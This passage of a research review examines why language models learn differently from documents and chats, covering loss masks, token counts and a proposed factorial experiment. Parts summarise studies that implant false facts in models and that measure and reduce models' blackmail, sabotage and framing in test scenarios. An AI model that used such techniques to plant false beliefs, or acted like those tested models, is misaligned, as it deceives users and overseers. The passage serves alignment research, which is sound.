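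Another experiment in the study shows that content matters when the mask and wrapper stay the same. The researchers trained one model on 2,700 documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density, then gave both 5,000 unrelated samples. The first scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the second 44.8%. Since both models trained on every token of similar documents, the mask can't explain the difference of about 11 points.

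### Why 27 times the tokens is not 27 times the learning

Training on 27 times as many tokens doesn't normally move the model's weights 27 times as far, because the software averages the loss and the optimiser rescales the gradients.

The loss formula given earlier divides by the number of trained tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the same averaging over a batch, the group of texts that the model processes before each update. The formulas in the animal study add up the loss without dividing, but the study lists its settings under the names used in Hugging Face's training tool, so the software probably averaged the loss.

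Even a summed loss would make little difference with the Adam optimiser. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the change in each parameter at each step, leaving out a tiny constant, as

$$\Delta = -\alpha\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat s}}$$

Here α is the learning rate, ĝ is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, and ŝ is a running average of their squares. If every gradient becomes 27 times as large, ĝ and √ŝ both grow by a factor of 27 and the step stays the same. The step is usually no larger than about α.

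The animal study used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly. With a batch size of 16, one pass through 2,500 examples takes about 156 steps, and the researchers allowed up to two passes. The learning rate fell from 0.0002 towards 0, averaging about 0.0001. If both models used these settings, no weight in either could move much more than 0.03 in total (313 steps of 0.0001). The actual number of steps may have differed because the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run.

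More tokens do make each step more reliable. A batch of 16 chats contains about 1,200 trained tokens, while 16 documents of 2,048 tokens contain about 33,000. The gradient from the document batch depends less on which examples it contains. Kingma and Ba point out that Adam takes smaller effective steps when gradients are noisy, because gradients of opposite sign cancel in ĝ but not in ŝ.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose a parameter's gradient has mean μ and varies between batches with standard deviation σ. Then ĝ averages μ and ŝ averages about μ² + σ², so the average step has size

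$$\frac{\alpha\,|\mu|}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}$$

With 27 times as many independent tokens in each batch, σ² falls to σ²/27. The average step then grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2/27}}$$

The extra tokens alone would multiply steady movement by a factor that is close to 1 when there is little noise and approaches √27, or about 5.2, when noise dominates. The true gain would probably be smaller, because words in the same document are not independent. The calculation also assumes that documents and chats push the weights in the same average direction, which is unlikely to be quite true.

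The extra tokens can also add content, such as new facts or familiar facts in new contexts. How much they add depends on the text, since the models of Berglund and colleagues learned far more from paraphrases than from identical copies. The animal documents fall somewhere between the two, because they covered 40 subject areas but repeatedly used phrases such as "welfare considerations".

### How to match the amount of training

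Researchers could match the two kinds of training in at least four ways, each of which leaves something else unequal.

| What to match | How to do it in the animal study | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens | Repeat each chat 27 times | The chat model takes 27 times as many steps and sees each reply 27 times |
| Steps | Give both models the same number of batches | Trained tokens per step and the amount of content |
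| Statements of each fact | Add chats until each claim appears equally often in the trained tokens | The surrounding text and how easy each statement is to predict |
| Weight movement | Adjust the learning rate until both models end up equally far from the original | The direction of the movement, and possibly the number of tokens |

Repeating the chats 27 times would take about 8,400 steps over two passes. Writing 27 times as many different chats and using larger batches would match both tokens and steps, but the chat model would then train on far more separate examples than the document model.

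Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, compared two ways of teaching models the contents of a document collection. They trained some models only on questions and answers about the documents, and trained others to reproduce the documents first and then answer the questions. They masked the prompts in both cases. To match the number of trained tokens, they also trained models on the questions and answers alone for 11 to 21 passes.

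The table shows accuracy on new questions about two collections, Common Corpus (CC) and CCI. The last column gives the best result from several document-training recipes, measured before a final step that blended each model with the original to restore its general abilities.

| Model and collection | Questions only | Questions only, tokens matched | Documents, then questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CC | 35.5% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
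| Qwen3-4B, CC | 42.4% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CCI | 53.0% | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, CCI | 75.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |

Matching the number of training tokens reduced the average lead of document training from 3.5 points to 1.9. All of the reduction came from CC, where extra passes helped the models trained only on questions. On CCI, the average lead grew because extra passes didn't help one model and hurt the other. This may be because repeating questions adds no new facts. Choosing the best document recipe also favours documents a little, so 1.9 points is probably an overestimate.

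*SPA* (2026), which compares methods of teaching models new text, also matches the number of training tokens across methods. This control matters because accuracy can rise with the amount of text. *SPA* reports that an earlier method reached only 58.2% accuracy with five generated texts per passage and did better with 27.

When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts, they varied the number of different documents but kept the number of training steps constant. For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked equally well. For one highly implausible claim, the score for belief in open-ended answers was 80% with 40,000 documents used once each, but 50% with 2,000 documents used repeatedly. New text therefore seems to matter most when the claim conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

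In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the false fact directly, but it helped considerably when the model had to apply the fact more broadly. ANIMA's unfamiliar situations are closer to the second kind of test, so variety could have affected its scores more than the number of tokens did.

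It is uncertain how many tokens a model needs to learn a fact. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models usually came to believe false facts after 1 to 5 million tokens. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports good recall after about a million tokens of similar training. By this standard, the animal study's chats contained too few tokens, while its documents probably contained enough.

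But fewer than a million tokens can be enough. In one case, Haroen and colleagues trained a model on only 220,000 tokens, and its accuracy on questions about the implanted claims rose from 33% to 100%. Slocum and colleagues increased the number of training steps along with the number of documents, so their threshold might depend on steps rather than tokens. A count of tokens per fact is also hard to apply to compassion, because a chat can demonstrate compassion without stating any particular claim.

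Haroen and colleagues report that the exact training settings matter little as long as "tokens per fact and total weight movement" stay constant. They observed this while tuning their own runs, not in a controlled experiment. If it holds more widely, a fair comparison needs to match both quantities. In the animal study, the training steps allowed similar amounts of weight movement, but the documents supplied many more tokens.

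Two models whose weights moved the same distance would not necessarily have learned equally either. One could have changed mainly to reproduce the style of a policy memo, while the other changed to give more sympathetic answers.

A model can learn different amounts from two sets of text with the same number of tokens, even when neither set consists of chats. Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with plain explanatory passages that stated the same false facts. The passages were shorter, so the researchers generated more of them to match the total number of tokens, but the documents still worked better.

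### How much the mask could have contributed

In the animal study, removing the mask would have added only about 0.1 million trained tokens to the chat model's 0.19 million. If learning depended mainly on token count, this would not have closed much of the gap. The effect could be larger if the user's questions contained useful information that the answers left out. Slocum and colleagues found that training on the user's turns helped to implant false facts. But in the yak question, the user mostly expresses concern for an animal, and learning to write such questions might not make a model's answers more compassionate.

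The mask may therefore have contributed to the 36-point gap, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not measure how much. They did not train the chat model with loss on the questions, or the document model with most of its tokens masked at random. Their documents and chats also differed in content, whereas Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared document and chat versions of the same content.

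## Does a difference remain when both kinds of text are trained as replies?

Descriptions and demonstrations still teach different things when a model trains on both as replies, so the loss mask can't fully explain the difference. In the clearest case, one description was as effective as up to 100 demonstrations, but only after the model had been trained on descriptions and demonstrations of other tasks. Studies that move the same information between documents and replies have conflicting results about which format works better. The mask may still matter indirectly, because a masked question can make its answer easy to predict, and the model then learns less from the answer.

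### Instructions and examples as completions

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) taught chat models to carry out procedures. Their descriptions are instructions, mostly short Python functions, and their demonstrations apply those functions to particular inputs. One function, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns the absolute value of the result. In a description, the prompt asks for Blaankle's code and the reply gives it. In a demonstration, the prompt might pose a word problem that applies Blaankle to −3, and the reply gives the answer, 6.

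They define a loss for each kind of text:

$$L_{\text{decl}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{exec}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

Here c is the context, which names the function or states the problem it solves, s is the text of the instruction, x is the input, and y is the solution. Cook and colleagues call these the declarative loss and the execution loss. Neither loss has a term for predicting c or x, so both are completion-only. The trained tokens always include the code.

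Training had two stages, which the researchers arranged in two ways:

| Order | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Instructions and examples for the practice functions | Instructions for the test functions |
| Retroactive | Instructions for all functions | Examples for the practice functions |

In both orders, the training data includes the code of the test functions but no examples of them in use. The researchers then ask the model to apply those functions without the code in the prompt.

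The arithmetic task used 1,000 functions generated at random from loops, conditions and simple operations. The main experiments used 100 of these for practice and 100 for testing. A similar task used real programming problems from the website Leetcode. The cipher task had three invented variations on well-known ciphers, and the model practised on Leetcode problems first. In the grammar task, the instructions were sets of rules for artificial languages, such as whether the verb comes before the subject. The model had to write a sentence that obeyed the rules, and a parser checked it.

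On the arithmetic task, no model could run the functions before training, as expected, since the functions were invented. Either stage of the proactive order alone produced little or no improvement, but after both stages Qwen3-14B answered correctly 37% of the time. The grammar results were similar, and either stage alone did about as well as stringing together random words from the vocabulary. After both stages, the models were still less reliable than when the instruction was in the prompt.

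The mask never changed, so it can't explain these failures. A model that went through stage 2 alone had trained on every token of the test functions' code and still couldn't run them. It lacked practice at connecting code with results, which successful models got from other functions. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that demonstrations of some chatbots helped a model act on descriptions of others.

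### One instruction for a hundred examples

Cook and colleagues then compared training on a single instruction with training on examples of the same function, after both models had gone through stage 1 of the proactive order. One instruction worked about as well as up to 100 examples, whether the model wrote out its reasoning or answered immediately.

The result is more striking because the description kept up with the demonstrations despite having far fewer trained tokens. Describing a function like Blaankle takes perhaps 40 tokens, while one hundred bare answers would come to a few hundred and one hundred written solutions to several thousand. In the animal-compassion study, by contrast, the documents had many times more trained tokens than the chats, so their advantage could have come from quantity.

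However, the comparison leaves out the data needed for the practice stage. Stage 1 needs 3,000 examples (30 for each of 100 practice functions) before the first instruction becomes useful. The method saves data only if a developer wants to teach many further procedures.

An instruction also contains information that a limited set of examples may lack. Some of the ciphers in Cook and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o shift each letter by a chosen number of places, and most examples on the web use a few popular shifts, such as 13. When they trained the model on examples with a similar imbalance, it did worse on uncommon shifts. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results, because the code covers every shift. Training on both the code and the unbalanced examples worked best.

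The advantage therefore comes from a difference in content, which would exist under any loss mask. A rule written as code specifies what to do with every input, while 100 examples may fit several rules.

The models also learned functions better from Python code than from equivalent English sentences, even though both were trained as replies. The gap was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that it exists because English is more ambiguous, or because pretraining has made models better at reasoning from code.

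### Why the masked prompts still mattered

The researchers wrote 20 different prompt templates for requesting the same kind of instruction, and found this variety essential. Because the templates were masked from the loss, the model never learned to write them. Varying them changed only the contexts in which the model learned to produce the code.

With a single template, the model could learn to recite the code only after that wording. A test problem is worded differently, so the model might never use the code there. Varied prompts make such a narrow association less useful for predicting the reply. In the experiments by Berglund and colleagues, the variety that helped was in the trained sentences, but variety in masked text can apparently provide some of the same benefit.

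Repetition with varied prompts could also partly replace the two-stage order. Cook and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a single mixture of all the arithmetic data. This model did worse than one trained in two stages, but it caught up as they added more copies of the test functions' code with different prompts and opening words. They think the early copies are largely wasted in a mixture because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to results.

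The retroactive order also worked, but it depended more on the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the second stage, the model first memorised the examples and only later got better at running the test functions. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, worked faster and better. On the Leetcode problems, the retroactive order did no better than training on the practice examples alone, probably because the models had already learned similar programs.

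Cook and colleagues found that large differences between instructions and examples remain when both are trained with completion-only loss. They did not repeat any of these experiments with loss on the prompts, so their results don't establish whether a different mask would make those differences larger or smaller.

### Documents about Claude's constitution, rewritten as replies

Kutasov and colleagues kept the information almost constant and changed the format from document to chat. Their synthetic documents were about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. To turn each document into a chat, they asked Claude to write a user's question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer.

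The comparison was repeated with several styles of document. One style says that Anthropic wants Claude to have a trait, another that Claude tends to have it, and another that Claude prefers to act that way. In every style, models trained on the documents did better than models trained on the chats on tests of factual recall and hallucination (invented information). On open-ended questions about values, they did only slightly better.

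Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand the gap, but they hypothesize that it comes from what the model has previously learned from each format. In pretraining, the model sees a great deal of true information in documents, so it is used to learning facts from them. It mostly uses chat data to learn how to apply what it already knows. If it then trains on replies full of unfamiliar claims, it might learn that the claims are true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic.

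The post doesn't state which tokens counted toward the loss. The questions were probably masked, but this is a guess. Completion-only loss is the usual choice for such chats, and Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the post, recommends it to other researchers.

Even then, both models trained on nearly all of the information, and on a similar amount of text if the rewording was light. This rules out the simplest loss-mask explanation, that the chat model does worse because it wasn't trained to produce the facts.

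The remaining possible explanations are the wrapper, the change from a document's voice to the assistant's, and the question placed before the information. If the researchers also trained on the questions, masking can't explain the difference, and the wrapper becomes the leading explanation.

### False facts in chats, with and without the user's turn

Only Slocum and colleagues tested the mask directly. Kutasov and colleagues cite this work in their post as another case in which documents taught facts better than chats, but the Slocum result depended on the mask.

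Their main experiments measure how deeply a model believes a false fact. They test whether the model applies the fact in tasks that never mention it, for instance by asking a model that has learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F to write code for a smart oven. They also have another model argue against the fact for several turns. Models given the fact only in a system prompt often used it in practical tasks, but many stopped affirming it when challenged. Models trained on documents usually continued to affirm it, except when the fact was wildly implausible. Putting a claim in the prompt and training on it therefore have quite different effects, even when both change the model's immediate answers.

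In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations. A language model generated situations in which an assistant's answer could support the false fact, and wrote a user message and a reply for each. The researchers trained one model with the user's turns masked, so that loss applied only to the replies, and another with loss on both sides of the conversation. The model trained only on replies absorbed the false facts less well than a model trained on documents, while the one trained on both sides did as well as the document model.

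This comparison keeps the wrapper and the words the same and changes only the mask. It is the best evidence that the standard mask can produce at least part of the reported advantage of documents. It also counts against Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that unfamiliar claims in replies teach the model that the assistant makes things up. If that were the cause, adding the user's messages to the loss should not have helped, because the replies stayed the same. The two studies used different models and tests, though, so they could have found different effects.

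Slocum and colleagues don't say why training on the user's turns helped. In their example conversation, a user who is designing a baking course asks for reading on temperature standards, and the assistant replies that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. The figure appears four times in the reply and never in the question, so masking the user's turns did not remove the fact from the loss, at least in this chat.

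Masking also removed little text. The question has 38 words and the reply about 180, so training on the question adds about a fifth to the trained text. In the same study, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions about plausible facts, and the full experiments used 40,000, so a fifth more text should make little difference.

Overfitting is another possibility. Shi and colleagues found that models trained with loss on prompts memorised their training replies less and predicted new replies better. A model that has to predict the user's messages too may rely less on the exact wording of the replies and more on the general claim. It would also learn what kinds of conversation involve the fact. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody has tested them on implanted facts.

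### How a masked question can weaken the answer

A masked question can also weaken learning by revealing the answer, just as a system prompt can by accounting for a German reply. Suppose a developer wants to teach the false baking temperature and "450" is a single token. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| User's question, masked | Probability of "450" in the reply | Loss at that token, in nats | Upward push on its score |
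|---|---|---|---|
| What oven temperature do professional bakers use for cakes? | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Do professional bakers use a hotter oven than 350°F for cakes? | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Why do professional bakers use 450°F for cakes? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reply could be identical in all three chats, with "450" as a trained token each time. But in the last chat, the model can copy the number from the question, so training on the reply teaches it little about cakes.

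A fact is usually hardest to predict at its first mention in a text, because the model can look back at that mention when predicting later ones. Full-sequence loss always includes the first mention, but completion-only loss excludes it whenever the question contains the fact, leaving only the easier mentions in the reply. With the last question in the table, full-sequence loss would strongly raise the probability of "450" in the user's turn, where the model has no earlier mention to copy. Completion-only loss would not, because it excludes that turn. The number of trained mentions can therefore be a poor measure of how much the model learns about a fact. In the baking reply, the model probably learns most from the first of the four mentions.

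The questions in the constitution experiment may well have given away part of their answers, because each had to be specific enough that a whole document would answer it. If a document explained that Claude puts honesty above agreeableness, Claude might have written the question "Would you rather be honest or agreeable?" The model could then easily copy most of the key words in the reply from the question. A recall test in which the model has to name Claude's priorities doesn't supply those words.

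Revealing questions, which contain their own answers, could also increase hallucination. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models trained with a code visible in the prompt learned to copy whatever code they were shown. A model trained on revealing questions might similarly learn to build its replies from the user's wording, and so confirm a principle that isn't in the constitution when a user asks about it. This would look much like the habit of fabrication that Kutasov and colleagues propose, but it would have a different cause. Copying should mostly lead the model to accept false suggestions, while a habit of fabrication should also make it invent answers to neutral questions.

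*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers some related evidence. Its hybrid method puts a masked statement of the fact before each training document. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from a system prompt alone, but they gave way under repeated challenge more easily than beliefs from ordinary document training, as the argument about revealing prompts would predict. However, the researchers used only 200 to 500 documents per fact for the hybrid method and 10,000 for ordinary training, and they wanted the hybrid model to believe whatever facts its prompt contained. Either difference could explain the weaker beliefs.

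Revealing questions probably cause some of the gap between documents and chats, but not all of it. They can't account for the baking conversation, where the question doesn't mention the temperature. In the animal-compassion study, documents still did better than chats after the researchers made the questions more neutral.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

The other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues compare different kinds of demonstration. They presumably used the same loss mask for all of these chat datasets, so masking can't easily explain the differences.

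The researchers wanted to reduce serious misconduct in fictional scenarios where a model had something to gain from blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, on average. They generated about 10,000 conversations with similar temptations and kept those in which the assistant resisted. Training on these conversations lowered the rate only to 15%, even though they all showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test.

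The researchers then changed how they produced the replies. They added a system prompt that asked for a quality such as openness or respect for rules, let the model respond, and deleted the prompt before training. In these replies, the assistant more often discussed the ethics of the situation before declining to misbehave. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain them.

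Both datasets demonstrated the same choice but differed in the words around it, which in the better dataset included statements of principle. The usual division between descriptions and demonstrations therefore does not hold here, since a reply can demonstrate good behaviour and also describe the values behind it.

The most efficient dataset resembled the test even less. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice lowered misconduct to about 1%, matching the effect of about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the replies. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19%,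 not far below its starting level.

The token counts probably include prompts, so they aren't exact counts of trained tokens, but a 28-fold difference is too large for that to matter much. Together with the result for single Python functions, this comparison suggests that the content of a reply can outweigh a very large difference in quantity.

The argument about revealing prompts also supports deleting the added system prompts. A request for openness would have made an open reply easier to predict, so training on that reply would presumably have changed the model less. In one variation, the researchers preceded some well-behaved replies with a prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training with this prompt reduced misconduct more than training without it. The prompt made good behaviour less expected, so the same replies presumably produced larger gradients.

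This last result has another possible explanation. The test scenarios give the model a strong goal and a reason to act badly, and a ruthless system prompt makes the training conversations more like those scenarios. The model could have learned to behave well despite such instructions. Either way, text that was probably masked changed what the model learned from the replies after it.

### When replies do better than documents

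Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, got the opposite result from Kutasov and colleagues. They turned web documents into pairs of instructions and answers, and trained models from scratch on either the documents or the pairs. The instructions came from templates based on about 18 million real queries, and at least 80% of the text in each answer was copied from the source document. They kept the total token count the same by limiting the pairs made from each document to roughly that document's length.

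The table gives results for models with 1.8 billion parameters on MixEval, a collection of questions from existing benchmarks, and on three of its parts.

| Test | Documents, 23 billion tokens | Pairs, 23 billion | Documents, 300 billion | Pairs, 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval, all questions | 17.8% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 3.2% | 13.2% | 20.4% | 20.9% |
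| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 45.2% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 5.2% | 33.2% | 13.6% | 38.0% |

The models trained on pairs did better overall with both collections of text, but it isn't clear that they learned more facts. TriviaQA is the closest of these tests to pure recall, and with the larger collection the difference there was half a point, which could easily be chance with 1,328 questions. The gains were much larger on DROP, where the model can find the answer in a passage. On MMLU, where guessing among four options would score about 25%, the models trained on documents did only slightly better than chance. They may have known more than they could express when asked a question.

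The test also favoured the pairs because it labelled instructions and answers the same way the pairs had in training, a format the document models had not trained on. Besides being arranged differently, the pairs were cleaner text. Patel and colleagues say that their method discards useless parts of web pages, such as headers and footers, and they used a judge model to remove poor answers.

The paper doesn't say whether the loss was masked. It describes the method as generating answers conditioned on instructions, which suggests completion-only loss. But the token budget includes the instructions, and the experiments use software designed for pretraining, where full-sequence loss is normal. The uncertainty matters less than usual for the main result, because the instruction-answer pairs outperformed the documents without having more trained tokens in either case. They had fewer if the instructions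 were masked and the same number if they weren't.

This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models learn knowledge better from documents. Unlike the models Kutasov and colleagues studied, these were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier tendency to learn facts from documents and conduct from chats. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation depends on that tendency, so it would not predict a document advantage here. Their documents were also written to teach a chosen set of facts, while ordinary web pages contain much that no test covers.

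Replies may also be better at changing a model's behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations influenced a model's behaviour in a separate test of gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and excessive medical diagnosis changed the model's answers on those subjects, but not its behaviour in later tasks. The topics and tests differed between the two formats, so the format may not be the reason.

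A better controlled comparison comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, for example that they are incapable. They then trained models on the same sentences in four settings, and used a questionnaire to measure how far the belief spread to kinds of response that the training had not covered. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

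| Setting of the sentences | Increase in choices that fit the belief, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

The order was the same in two other models. The loss on held-out sentences fell by similar amounts in all four settings, so the models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in each. In Qwen3-8B, the worksheet sentences were the easiest to learn and had the smallest wider effect. A model can therefore learn the same words to the same degree but generalise from them differently, depending on who appears to be speaking.

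Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to the model producing the sentences as its own replies. Grammatical person doesn't seem to be the reason, because the first-person thought record had less effect than another person's thoughts. They report that the loss covered the reply and its end marker, but they don't describe the mask separately for the other settings. If the loss covered only the target sentences in each setting, the difference comes from the masked text around them. If it also covered the worksheet's fixed wording, that wording may have diluted the effect, but the loss fell by a similar amount, so dilution is unlikely to explain why the effect was half as large.

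The results also fit one finding of the constitution experiment, that documents had their clearest lead on recall and hallucination and only a small one on open-ended questions, which Kutasov and colleagues regard as closer to a test of behaviour. Training in the assistant's own voice may help a model act on a belief even when documents teach it the facts better.

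## What experiment would separate the mask from the kind of knowledge?

A factorial experiment would separate the mask from the kind of knowledge by training models on every combination of content, loss mask and wrapper. With two options for each, there are eight combinations, or cells. No published study appears to have run all eight, though several have run some of them. The full experiment could take hundreds of training runs, because the effects in earlier work are small compared with the variation between runs.

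### Eight ways to teach one habit

Suppose an invented chatbot called Corvin gives the weather in kelvin, a scale on which a mild day is about 295. Each training text has an opening and a completion. The opening has to work both as a heading in a document and as a user's question in a chat.

| Content | Wrapper | Loss | Trained words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Raw text | Completion-only | Corvin gives the weather in kelvin. |
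| Description | Raw text | Full-sequence | How does Corvin report the weather? Corvin gives the weather in kelvin. |
| Description | Chat template | Completion-only | Corvin gives the weather in kelvin. |
| Description | Chat template | Full-sequence | How does Corvin report the weather? Corvin gives the weather in kelvin. |
| Demonstration | Raw text | Completion-only | It is 295 kelvin in Lisbon. |
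| Demonstration | Raw text | Full-sequence | Corvin, how warm is it in Lisbon? It is 295 kelvin in Lisbon. |
| Demonstration | Chat template | Completion-only | It is 295 kelvin in Lisbon. |
| Demonstration | Chat template | Full-sequence | Corvin, how warm is it in Lisbon? It is 295 kelvin in Lisbon. |

A raw document has no reply, so researchers must decide which part to treat as its completion. The simplest rule is to mask the opening and train on everything after it. The same words then count towards the loss in both the document and chat formats, and only the role markers differ. Those markers should stay masked in every condition.

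A real version of this experiment would need thousands of varied texts, each perhaps 200 tokens long with 40 in the opening. Full-sequence loss would then cover all 200 tokens, and completion-only loss would cover the 160 after the opening. To equalize the number of trained tokens, the full-sequence conditions could compute loss on a random 80% of their tokens.

The openings should not contain the word "kelvin", because a masked opening that reveals the unit would make the completion too easy to predict. The descriptions should mention only the weather, because stating that Corvin uses kelvin for everything would add information that the weather demonstrations lack.

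Training in the description cells might barely change a model's behaviour without earlier practice at turning instructions into behaviour, as Cook and colleagues found. Every model should therefore start with the same practice on other invented chatbots, using both wrappers and both masks.

### Three outcomes

The experiment needs to score recall and behaviour separately. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about values they wanted it to have. The model got better at naming those values before it reliably acted on them.

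Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a larger gap. They trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trade runs, then on demonstrations in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained with 2% of the demonstrations changed to favour the cheaper crew followed it 13% of the time. Both versions had similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates.

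For Corvin, the three outcomes could be:

- Recall: which unit does Corvin use for the weather?
- Behaviour in familiar situations: how warm is it in a city that the training texts never mentioned?
- Behaviour in new situations: what does Corvin give as an oven setting or a patient's temperature, or write in code for a thermostat?

Tan and colleagues detected small changes in behaviour by measuring the log-probabilities of ten fixed responses. The Corvin tests could likewise measure the log-odds of a fixed reply in kelvin against the same reply in Celsius. Researchers should also read some freely generated replies, since training can raise the probability of a sentence without the model ever producing it.

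The same questions should go to a second chatbot with no special habit. If every chatbot starts using kelvin, the model has not learned a fact about Corvin. Google DeepMind's researchers once saw a habit spread similarly when they tried to teach a model to ask for clarification of vague requests, and it began asking even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### What each account predicts

The table gives each account in its simplest form, in which only one factor matters.

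| Account | Recall | Familiar situations | New situations | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mask matters | Full-sequence cells score higher | Full-sequence cells score higher | Full-sequence cells score higher | Both masks give the same scores |
| The wrapper matters | Raw-text cells score higher | Chat cells score higher | Chat cells score higher | The same words give the same scores in both wrappers |
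| The content matters | Description cells score higher | Demonstration cells score higher | The two kinds of content differ, in either direction | Descriptions and demonstrations give the same scores when mask and wrapper match |

The wrapper predictions follow Kutasov and colleagues' idea that models learn facts from documents and conduct from chats. Recall is an easy test for the content account to pass, because only the descriptions contain the statement the model has to recall. New situations are a fairer test, because neither the descriptions nor the demonstrations cover them.

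More than one account could be partly right. The mask might matter only in chats, for example, or only for descriptions. A factorial design can detect such combinations, which experiments that change one factor at a time can miss.

Researchers could test the mask account more sharply by repeating the chat descriptions with a question that reveals the answer, such as "Why does Corvin give the weather in kelvin?" The account predicts that completion-only loss will then teach the unit less well than before, while full-sequence loss will still teach it. If recall under completion-only loss does not fall, revealing questions are probably not an important reason why chats teach facts less well.

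### Parts of the design that researchers have run

Slocum and colleagues came closest to running this experiment on descriptions. They trained on chats with and without loss on the user's turns, and they also tried several masks on documents. They masked the first third of each document, or added a masked summary or a masked request for the document before it. They also put the same request and document in a chat, as the user's message and the assistant's reply, which changes the format but keeps the words and the mask.

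Their aim was to stop the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations. Masking part of the text helped, but some of the methods also weakened the model's belief in it. Chats with masked user turns could work well when mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats, so any comparison of masks should keep the added data the same. None of these experiments included a matching set of demonstrations.

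Baines and colleagues varied the content and kept the wrapper fixed. Their charter had seven clauses, two of which never affected the choices in the chat demonstrations. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. They then replaced documents that demonstrated the two clauses with the same number of tokens of descriptions.

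The gain shrank "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. About 9 of GLM's 34 points and 7 of Gemma's 11 remained if those are the shares lost, or about 25 and 4 if they are the shares kept. Either way, demonstrations taught the clauses better than descriptions when both were in documents, which is evidence that the mask and the wrapper don't fully explain the gain. But most conditions had only one training run, and the documents still demonstrated the other five clauses.

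Chatterjee and colleagues tested a grid of loss weights that covers the mask for demonstrations in chats, but their benchmarks could not show whether a model had learned a particular habit.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) compares masks more cleanly, though it varies the mask only within the reply. Each reply gives an answer and then a justification. One set of models trained on both parts and another only on the justification, with the same data, settings and random seeds. Masking the answer raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. The same method would work for an opening and a completion.

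### A description that the model never has to predict

The first control puts the description only in masked tokens. Each chat has a system prompt stating that Corvin gives the weather in kelvin, followed by a question and reply about something else, such as bus times. The loss covers only the reply. The description does not help predict the reply, so the model should learn almost nothing about Corvin. If its recall of the description improves, the most likely cause is a mistake in the mask.

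The reply should not use kelvin, because the masked description would then suppress learning of the habit, as in the inoculation experiments. A researcher could mistake that suppression for evidence that the description had no effect. It would be better to run the version with kelvin replies separately, with the prediction that it teaches the habit less well than demonstrations without the description.

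All tests of this control should leave out the system prompt. The hybrid method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* taught a model to treat new facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. The model did so in 86% of its answers to simple questions after training on 10,000 facts, up from 9% before. Masked text can therefore teach a model how to use a prompt, so a test that included the prompt would measure that skill as well as any memory of the fact.

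### Training on 4% of a document

The second control would test whether documents do better because they have more trained tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh reported that their chats had 3.7% as many trained tokens as their documents, so this control would keep every document whole but compute loss on a random 3.7% of its tokens. A 2,048-token document would then have about 76 trained tokens, close to the average for one of their chat replies.

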